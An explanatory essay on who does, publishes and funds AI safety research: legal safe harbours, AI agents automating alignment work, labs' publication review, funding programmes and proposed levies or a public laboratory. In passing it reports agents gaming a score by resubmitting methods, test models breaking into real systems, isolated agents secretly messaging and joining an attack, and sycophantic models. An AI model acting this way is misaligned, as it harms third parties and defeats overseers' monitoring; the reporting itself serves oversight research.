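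American lawmakers have given independent AI researchers little legal protection. In August 2026 disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills on frontier AI, four of them already law, from seven states. It found that none contained a safe harbour for security researchers who use frontier models, and that the bills' "good faith" clauses did not cover independent testing. New York exempts accredited universities from the duties it places on developers when they do academic AI research, but it does not exempt independent researchers. The federal standards institute, NIST, recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers in draft guidance from January 2025, but the guidance is voluntary and still unfinished.

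Even a generous safe harbour would protect only the access researchers already have. It would let them test a chatbot without fear of losing their accounts, but it wouldn't give them the model's weights or training data.

### AI agents as safety researchers

All these comparisons assume that people do the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents worked on the weak-supervisor problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. They reported that the agents outperformed human researchers, and wrote that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back.

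In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including sycophancy, deception and making things up. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to read. Each agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

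The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test had closed 30 points of a 60-point gap, or half. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two tests, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other gives 40%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that made no progress on even one test scored zero.

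The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers averaged 20%. The best human came much closer to the agents, and Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

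Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents could revise theirs, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates their ability because some attempts will score well by luck. For three of the seven failures, every human idea either didn't improve safety across the tests or damaged the model's general abilities. A person who saw that result might have fixed the problem on a second try. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better with more time and a stronger incentive.

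Still, the difference in cost is striking. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips and the monitoring, and the agents produced around 150 tested ideas. One person's eight hours cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

This could help academic groups considerably. The main experiments used small open-weight models and one chip at a time, and Anthropic has released the code. A doctoral student with a modest grant could now try more ideas in a weekend than a research team used to try in months. Universities struggle to keep staff, but that would matter less if agents did part of the work.

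But when ideas become plentiful, research is limited by the computing power to test them, and labs have most of it. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test would need long, expensive runs. A lab could afford hundreds of these, while an academic group might manage a few. Academics would also rent their agents from the labs, which set the price and the rules and can use newer models first.

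One part of the study was impossible outside Anthropic because it used an unreleased checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of the company's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, worked on this checkpoint and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If this holds up more widely, a lab could do much of its alignment work quickly and cheaply on models that outsiders have never seen.

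The agents can only work on failures that someone has learned to measure, because they need a test score to improve. The version of the report on Anthropic's website was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

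Much alignment research requires judgements that are hard to check, such as whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even agents that don't cheat could make systematic mistakes in these judgements which neither people nor other agents notice, so a lab might believe it had aligned a model when it hadn't. Automating research would make this worse if it produced more arguments than people had time to examine. Academic groups could do much of the checking, and design better tests for the agents to aim at, without a lab's computing power. They would still need the lab to give them access to its newest models.

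## How do a company's interests affect the safety research it does and publishes?

Academics can check only what a lab lets them see, so it matters whether the lab's commercial interests affect what it studies and publishes. Those interests could influence which questions managers choose to pursue and how many people and chips they assign to each. They could also affect which results the company publishes, how it words them and whether it changes a product because of them. Much of the evidence comes from former employees, often anonymous, and people who leave unhappy are probably more likely to talk to journalists.

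### Questions, staff and time

Nobody seems to have published a case of a lab's managers turning down a safety project because the results might cost the company money. Labs do neglect some subjects, such as the effects of everyday AI use, but there could be other reasons, including the difficulty of the work.

Strauss and colleagues point to a gap in Clio, a tool Anthropic built to find patterns in people's conversations with Claude while protecting their privacy. Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not businesses that reach Claude through an API. Anthropic may have had a legitimate reason to leave those businesses out, since they may not want a supplier to study their data. Even so, Anthropic's researchers could not use Clio to learn how Claude behaved in other companies' products.

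An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that researchers there avoided some projects nobody had forbidden, because they saw little point in putting so much time into a paper they expected the company to block. This is one person's account, but it might explain why documented refusals are hard to find, since a project that nobody proposes leaves no record.

There is better evidence about staff and computing power, at least at OpenAI, which never gave its Superalignment team the chips it had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He said they had not coordinated their departures and that people were just "individually giving up". His figure is a critic's estimate, made four months after he left, and it doesn't show that managers wanted these people to leave.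 But his account does suggest that the researchers thought they could no longer do much good there.

OpenAI's safety staff were sometimes short of time too. Unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) that the company gave the staff nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. In that time, a team can run its existing tests, but it can hardly develop new ones or retrain a model that fails.

### What OpenAI lets its researchers publish

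Most companies that do research have some form of publication review, in which other staff check a paper before release and can change, delay or stop it. Companies have good reasons to do this, because a paper might reveal trade secrets, users' private information or a method for attacking the model. Critics of AI labs complain that reviewers also stop papers because publishing them would make the company look bad.

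According to Transformer, labs began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish, as they turned research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but thought this would probably be harder now.

The anonymous former employee described OpenAI's review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. A former researcher, also anonymous and possibly the same person, said claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Transformer's article does not include a reply from OpenAI.

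A double standard of this kind could mislead the public even if every published paper were accurate. Suppose a lab's researchers produce 20 reassuring results and 20 worrying ones, all equally sound. If reviewers clear 18 of the reassuring results but only 6 of the worrying ones, the public will see 24 papers, and three-quarters of them will be reassuring, compared with half of the original results. Someone who carefully checked all 24 papers would find no errors that revealed this imbalance.

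Miles Brundage made a milder complaint under his own name when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He had led its policy research and then a team that advised its executives on preparing for AGI. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable for companies and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

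Brundage's account is credible because he showed little sign of a grudge. In the same post, he called the job essentially his dream job and said that most people considering working at OpenAI should do so. But he was mainly talking about policy research, which he thought was often better suited to being done outside a company than technical safety work was. He did not say that OpenAI had suppressed a finding about a dangerous model.

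OpenAI's economists had a similar dispute with the company in 2025. Economics is not safety research in the usual sense, but a forecast of mass unemployment could be about as unwelcome to an AI company as a report that its model is dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises WIRED's investigation into why Tom Cunningham left the economics team that September. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other anonymous sources said the company had become more cautious about publishing on harms such as job losses and preferred good news, like a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

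Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But because it puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it writes about, or that it should be careful about publicising problems it has not solved. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

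OpenAI has since published on job losses in *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), which warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". In April 2026 Morningstar reported that OpenAI's economists put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, and thought that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to grow in number than to disappear. So OpenAI does let its economists publish on the subject, although this conclusion was fairly comfortable for the company. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, which explains how the economics team chooses its topics, begins with the team's strong belief that AI is transformational. The economists may be right about that, but sceptics would probably choose different questions.

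### Google DeepMind's stricter rules

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules at about the same time, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Several outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the newspaper's interviews with current and former DeepMind scientists and did not confirm it independently. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025).

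Keeping a new training method secret for six months is normal for a company. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, so if a company delays a safety finding by six months, anyone might already be able to download the kind of model it describes.

DeepMind's researchers also said that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, though Google might be expected to want that published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* explains that such papers could have seemed hostile. If so, the companies' wish to stay on decent terms kept users from learning about faults in a product they relied on. It is unclear how many of the papers affected by the rules were about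 safety. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

In November 2026, some of the company's staff were still complaining about legally binding limits on what they could say about AI. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration with these limits in the London office. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* traces them to non-disclosure agreements, which forbid staff to reveal confidential information. These agreements can restrict more than publication review does, because they may also cover what a researcher tells a journalist or a friend.

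In 2024 a group of whistleblowers said OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Contracts like these, and the dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, help explain why so many critics of labs stay anonymous. They are also a reason not to treat researchers' silence as a sign that they are content.

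### How and when labs report their results

A researcher can slant a result without anyone telling them to. Brundage wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day, and he was sure some bias had entered his own analysis. A nonprofit manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues worried that people trust the labs because they have the best scientists, and don't allow for the labs' business reasons to make their models look "extremely robust".

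A company's choice of words can greatly affect what readers focus on. In its letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for its models' break-ins, which moved attention from the model to the test.

Companies also sometimes publish safety information only after releasing a model. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025, it said that the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, three weeks later. On 2 April, before the card came out, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Earlier that year, OpenAI was also weeks late with the report on its Deep Research model.

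Google's card was late and six pages long. In August 2025, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the card had no real detail about outside tests, according to Fortune (2025). Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson defended the company's approach.

None of this shows that the tests found anything alarming. A simpler explanation is that Google was busy and finished the performance scores first, because it needed them on launch day to attract customers and could sell the model without the safety report.

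### Whether anyone acts on the result

OpenAI has described a case in which it did not act on a warning. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter people so much that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because users who had tried the update liked it, and it later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts were vague, and its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, but OpenAI still gave its users' approval more weight than its experts' judgement.

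Labs have also made expensive decisions against their commercial interests, such as Anthropic's delay of Mythos. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that companies' own safety teams have probably contributed more than anyone else to the technical measures protecting AI systems. Shah has an interest in thinking so, but he is probably right, since only a lab can retrain a closed model. Much of this work applies known methods to the next product, which rarely makes an interesting paper, so some of it goes unpublished.

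### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means using safety work to gain trust without reducing risk. Transformer contrasts it with the behavior of tobacco companies, which confused the public about the danger when their own research linked cigarettes to lung cancer. According to Transformer, AI companies openly say that their technology could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who have to build it before someone worse does, and their safety research makes this easier to believe.

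Critics have for years accused AI companies of using warnings about danger as publicity. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, citing the danger of misuse, some people asked whether it was a publicity stunt, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was then weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took his statement as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

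The marketing theory does not fit Hubinger's post very well. A company might gain from a reputation for building something powerful, but admitting that it has no plan for controlling it seems unlikely to attract investors. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Anthropic's own message was more conventional. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about both the benefits and the risks, and was building models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

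The charge of safety-washing is hard to test from what labs say, because critics can call a reassuring statement a cover-up and an alarming one hype. The researchers' sincerity doesn't settle the question either, since they may do honest work that their employer uses mostly for recruiting and lobbying.

A company's sincerity about safety is easier to judge by what it gives up. A company that only wanted to be trusted would have little reason to pay for safety measures that customers and politicians never notice, or to delay a product that was ready to sell. The delay of Mythos is therefore some evidence of sincerity, unless circumstances forced it. OpenAI got good publicity in 2023 for promising chips for safety research, then kept much of the computing power for other things, which is evidence against its sincerity. It also helps to know whether a lab promised to publish a study before it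 knew the result, and whether outsiders can repeat the work. A company may do well on one project and badly on the next, so it is better to judge particular promises and projects than whole companies.

### Bad news that labs published themselves

Labs have published a good deal that hurts their own interests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In August OpenAI published a report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research also investigated and analysed more than 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI,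 which sells agents to businesses, and outsiders could not have learned so much without its records.

But OpenAI could not have kept the break-in itself secret. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI still deserves credit for the detail it released, but once a victim has disclosed an attack, the company responsible has a strong reason to publish its own version. Such reports are therefore weaker evidence of openness than they seem.

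Findings that no victim would have reported are better evidence. In August 2026, not long before its planned share sale, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would get out of control from "very low" to "low". "Low" is still reassuring, and Anthropic chose the scale, but outsiders would have had little basis for objecting if it had left the rating unchanged. Similarly, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a finding it could easily have kept to itself.

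The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models is harder to interpret. A company has little to lose by criticising a competitor, so Anthropic's report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated terrorist plots is weak evidence of its candour. Its statement that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models is stronger evidence. Both companies also took a risk by letting a competitor publish findings about their faults.

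That arrangement may have solved the problem that reportedly worried Google DeepMind, because neither company could treat criticism it had invited as an attack. But each company also knew that the other was writing about it at the same time, which gave both a good reason to be fair and may have made them too gentle.

### What nobody outside can count

A lab that publishes six worrying results may have found six or sixty. Readers cannot tell what share the company withheld without knowing the total, and further disclosures do not solve this, however damaging they are. A company could publish several embarrassing reports in good faith while its lawyers held up a much worse one.

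Counting the faults each lab publishes can also make the wrong lab look dangerous. Suppose one lab tests its models thoroughly, finds 40 serious faults and publishes half of them, while another does little testing, finds five and publishes them all. The first lab has withheld 20 faults and the second none, but the first has still disclosed four times as many and will probably get worse press coverage. Former employees can reveal some of what a company withheld, but most of them know about their own team's projects rather than everything that went unpublished.

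Medicine has a partial remedy for unpublished results. Researchers enter a drug trial in a public register before they know the outcome, so anyone can notice if the results never appear. A lab could similarly give an outsider a list of its planned evaluations before running them. The list would leave out the informal experiments that turn up many surprises, and the projects that researchers never proposed because they expected the lawyers to reject them.

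## Who pays for safety research outside the companies, and on what terms?

Researchers outside a lab can publish results that the lab might have kept to itself, but somebody has to pay for their salaries and computing power. Philanthropists and governments seem to provide most of the publicly reported cash. AI companies also give, often as credits for using their own models or computers. A $1,000 credit usually costs the company less than $1,000, and the researcher can't spend it anywhere else.

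A funder can influence research by choosing the topics, picking the recipients or asking to approve papers before publication. It can also decide whether recipients can use models they couldn't otherwise study. Funders are usually open about the topics, but they often put the publication rules in contracts that only the recipients see.

### A company's own grants

In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, began offering safety researchers grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive later tampering and ways to estimate the most harm a model could do after its release, but researchers can also propose their own.

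The company deserves some credit for these suggestions, because it releases open-weight models itself, and a grantee might show that anyone can strip their safeguards in an afternoon. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) requires grantees who use the company's materials or mention the company to submit their work for its written approval before publishing. The terms set no deadline for the company's answer and do not limit its reasons for refusing. Since the grant consists of credits for the company's service, this rule probably covers nearly everything grantees produce.

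The company also picks the recipients at its sole discretion. Grantees own their papers and data, but they give the company a permanent licence to use them for any legal purpose, including training its products. They must cover the company's costs if someone sues it over their work, while the company limits its liability to them to $100. Lawyers often write terms this broad as a precaution. The company says it encourages grantees to publish, and it may well approve every paper. A university can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides the standard terms, though few would spend much on lawyers for $50,000 in credits.

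Thinking Machines Lab gives its grantees access to models, technical support and regular check-ins for up to six months, according to its *Safety Research Grants*.

OpenAI apparently asked for less when its Superalignment team gave grants. It wanted a brief email every quarter and expected recipients to make their results public at the end. Its fellowship for graduate students was worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

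### Funds with several donors

In June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when many AI systems from different organisations interact. The partners are Google.org, Google's charitable arm; ARIA, a British government research agency; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity; and Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives a sudden flurry of economic activity as an example of what interacting agents might cause.

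The safety of interacting AI systems is a good subject for outside funding. IAPS found no papers on it when it reviewed the labs' publications up to 2024. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders will consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem an applicant wants to study. They set the general topics, drawing partly on their own papers, and consider the applications together. Awards can reach $1 million over one or two years, and a for-profit company can take part in a project but cannot lead it.

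Each funder may attach further conditions to the awards it pays for, and winners see these only in their final documents. So an applicant can't tell in advance whether Google DeepMind, for instance, would want to read a paper before publication. The call does not promise access to anyone's models. The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

Schmidt Sciences manages the call and usually awards the money as gifts. Its *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) explains that a gift needs only a simple letter, whereas a grant needs a contract signed by both sides, with clauses covering issues like intellectual property. Gifts also require less reporting, and researchers normally keep the rights to what they produce.

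Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress "among other factors". That is awkward for a professor who wants to take on a doctoral student for four or five years. The funder can pay for several years at once where the law or a university's rules require it.

It also limits overhead, the share of an award that a university takes for buildings and administration, to 10%. American universities often charge their own government overhead of more than 50% of a project's direct costs. Thinking Machines pays no overhead. A university that accepts such money has to cover the remaining overhead from other sources, so it partly subsidises the research for which the donor gets credit.

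The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for leading AI companies, runs an older joint fund, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor. The total is over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund chooses the topics and has issued separate calls for proposals on subjects such as biosecurity. Its *AISF AI Agent Evals RFP*, a call for research on testing AI agents, required the work to apply directly to frontier models, which would exclude a good deal of theory.

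In December 2025 the fund announced 11 recipients, which had received more than $5 million between them. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from over 100 proposals. Only four were universities. Judging by their titles, at least seven of the projects were mainly about testing models or measuring how much models could help an attacker.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, originally ran the fund independently of the companies. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, a trade body of AI companies, took over. The Forum now manages grants for research that could find fault with its members' models. It calls its selection process rigorous, but its announcement does not name the reviewers. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

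### Fellowships and computing power

Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays early-career researchers to work on AI safety for about four months. The funding-listings website Granted gives the terms as $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing power. It puts the total at more than $75,000 per fellow, but this is much too low, because seventeen weeks of the stipend come to about $65,000 and the computing power adds another $60,000.

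Applicants don't need a doctorate or any published papers, and Anthropic has taken people from physics and cybersecurity. Few academic grants are as good as this programme for someone who wants to enter the field. But Anthropic recruits the fellows through its careers page, so the programme also helps it find future staff.

Smaller companies pay for fellowships too. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) describes a gift from Mace AI, a security company in Miami, for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia. The student will study interpretability and related subjects in the 2026–27 academic year, and the company may renew the gift. Mace AI tests AI agents for businesses, so it could benefit from better methods, but it has no frontier model to defend. The university did not disclose the sum.

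In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $50 million a year in computing power to UK research. Computing power can give researchers more freedom than model credits, because they can choose which open-weight models to run, but it doesn't give them access to closed models. It is unclear how much of Nvidia's pledge will go to safety research. BOLD, an Oxford centre linked to the pledge, looks for more efficient and open ways to build AI that are also better aligned with human needs. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, is giving BOLD about £8 million at first, with more to follow after an assessment in autumn 2026.

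### Philanthropy and public money

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months when it published *A Call for AI Safety Research* under its former name, Open Philanthropy. That is about four times what the AI Safety Fund, a joint industry fund, raised in total. Coefficient Giving listed the research areas after consulting its technical advisers, and it was open to proposals ranging from a quick grant for API credits to the launch of a new organisation. Some of this money goes back to the labs, because researchers have to buy credits from them to test closed models.

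The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest example of public funding, although companies and philanthropists also contribute. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners included economists from Yale and MIT, probably not obvious recruits for a lab, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

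The UK AI Security Institute published its research priorities and invited researchers to propose projects within them. A member of its network then helped each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal over four weeks. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute says that these helpers did not sit on the panel that judged the final versions.

The same guidance allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was a funder from the start, so it could have influenced which projects were chosen, though there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI joined later and says it paid for more of the proposals that had already passed review.

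Some of the project's advisers also have ties to labs or grantees. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, is an adviser. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won a grant. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing published suggests that Bengio judged his own organisation's proposal. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when a fund wants advice from the best-known people in a small field.

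Recipients can get help with computing as well as cash. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, reported that Amazon Web Services would provide up to £5 million in cloud credits, and the project can also offer API credits. The institute normally pays cash monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. A large university can wait for the money more easily than a new nonprofit.

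The date of the next comparable funding round is unclear. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said applications would open that summer. By August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government gave the institute another £120 million for testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government did not say how much would go to outside researchers.

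The institute has also run a smaller Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

| Programme | Sum | Who sets the topics | Who picks recipients | Can they publish without permission? | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Up to $50,000 each, in credits | Applicants; company suggests some | The company | No, if the work uses its materials or names it | Yes |
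| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million in total | The five funders | The funders | Undisclosed; funders may add conditions | Undisclosed |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total | The fund | The fund; reviewers undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic fellowship | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month in computing | Anthropic sets the field; choice of project unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
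| Nvidia's UK pledge | $50 million a year | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million in total | The funder and its advisers | The funder | Unclear | Can pay for API credits |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in the first round | Applicants, within the institute's priorities | Expert reviewers and a board; funders may also score | Undisclosed; terms are in the funding agreement | API credits possible |

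The gaps in the publication column matter most. A funder that never interferes with publication loses nothing by publicly promising not to. Researchers could then compare offers before they apply, and readers of a paper could check whether its funder had the power to block it.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Some new bodies combine public money with support from the companies. In October 2026 the UK government announced one of these, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is a research organisation rather than a company like OpenAI. It will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

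The government is giving £100 million. Its announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says that OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits. Both companies will provide trusted access to their models. Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate with the new body, and the company "will look to provide" access to its models, which is a weaker commitment.

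Two-thirds of the announced £300 million is therefore credits. The organisation can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment with them, and their real value depends on prices OpenAI and Anthropic set. If either company withdrew, the organisation would still have its public funding, but it might have to rebuild tools its staff had designed around that company's models.

The government describes the organisation as independent and non-profit. Non-profit status stops owners taking a profit, but it doesn't determine who appoints the directors or who can approve publications. The government has not yet named the scientific advisory committee, and Eastern Eye reported that details of the organisation's remit and operations were still missing. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) presents the project as part of a British strategy of setting up institutions outside existing departments,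 with the country acting as an "honest broker" on AI.

The companies' support is a smaller problem here than it would be for an organisation that certified their models. OpenAI has little reason to mind if the Biosecurity Lab finds a new way to detect a virus, but it might object if the lab's scientists found that one of its models gave dangerous help to someone trying to make a virus. This could happen, because the planned research covers biological risks from AI itself. The government could prevent much of this problem by publishing an agreement that credits and access will continue whatever the scientists report.

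### An independent fund

Donors can loosen the tie between payer and researcher by giving to a fund and letting people with no stake in AI companies choose the projects. ARM Fund, a grantmaker concerned with AI risk, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that labs prefer solutions that also help them financially, and that researchers who don't depend on labs may be more willing to criticise them. It also thinks that labs favour methods that suit their strengths, such as experiments on large models, and neglect others.

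The ARM Fund has an interest in this conclusion because it is asking for donations. The AI Safety Fund did concentrate on testing models, as the ARM Fund complained. But Anthropic's fellowship counts against the ARM Fund's claim that labs did little to train newcomers.

An independent fund has its own biases. Its donors and staff hold views about which dangers are serious, and a researcher who thinks those dangers are exaggerated may find it hard to get a grant. If one fund became dominant, its mistakes would affect the whole field, so several funds with different views would be safer. A fund also cannot make labs give its grantees access to their models.

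Independence also has to last. The AI Safety Fund had an independent administrator for less than two years before that administrator closed and the companies' trade body took over. An endowment would help, because it pays for grants from the returns on a large sum given at the start, so a donor who disliked the results couldn't cut off next year's money.

Independent funds already exist on a modest scale, and the Alignment Project shows that a public body can run one with money from labs. But the labs give voluntarily, so they can stop at any time, and a lab that gives nothing still benefits from the research.

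### A compulsory levy

A levy would make every large lab pay, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or its spending on computing power, and a public body would give the money to researchers. Those who create the risk would pay, and no lab would fall behind its competitors by contributing. Even at a rate of 0.1% of revenue, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

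Britain has tried this with gambling. Gambling companies used to make voluntary donations towards research and treatment, which left researchers dependent on the industry they studied. Since April 2025 the companies have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers lose. UKRI, the public body that also supports BOLD, distributes the fifth of the money set aside for research.

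An AI levy would be harder to design. A charge on revenue would miss a developer that gave away a powerful open-weight model, while a charge on computing power would also hit companies that used their chips for weather forecasting. Labs could move some of their operations abroad, or cut their own safety teams and say they had already paid. A government that wanted to attract AI companies might also steer the money away from embarrassing questions, so an independent body would need to choose the projects.

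No government appears to charge AI labs a levy of this kind. A more familiar demand is that labs spend a fixed share of their own research budgets on safety. In 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked for at least a third. That would probably raise far more money than a levy, but the labs would still decide what to study and could count work that mainly improved their products as safety research.

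### A public laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. An equivalent for AI safety could train its own large models, give visiting academics the weights, checkpoints and training data, and let them publish their findings without asking a company. OpenAI itself says that independent researchers often struggle to do alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

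CERN's founding agreement would be a good model in that it requires the organisation to make its results public and rules out work for military purposes. Member states pay according to their national income, so no single donor can easily control the research.

The comparison is weaker on secrecy, because a frontier model has immediate commercial and military value and a newly discovered particle does not. Governments might refuse to share the best models with one another, and some results would be too dangerous to publish. If the laboratory kept up with the frontier, it would also be another competitor in the race that many safety researchers want to slow, but if it fell far behind, its findings might not apply to the newest commercial models.

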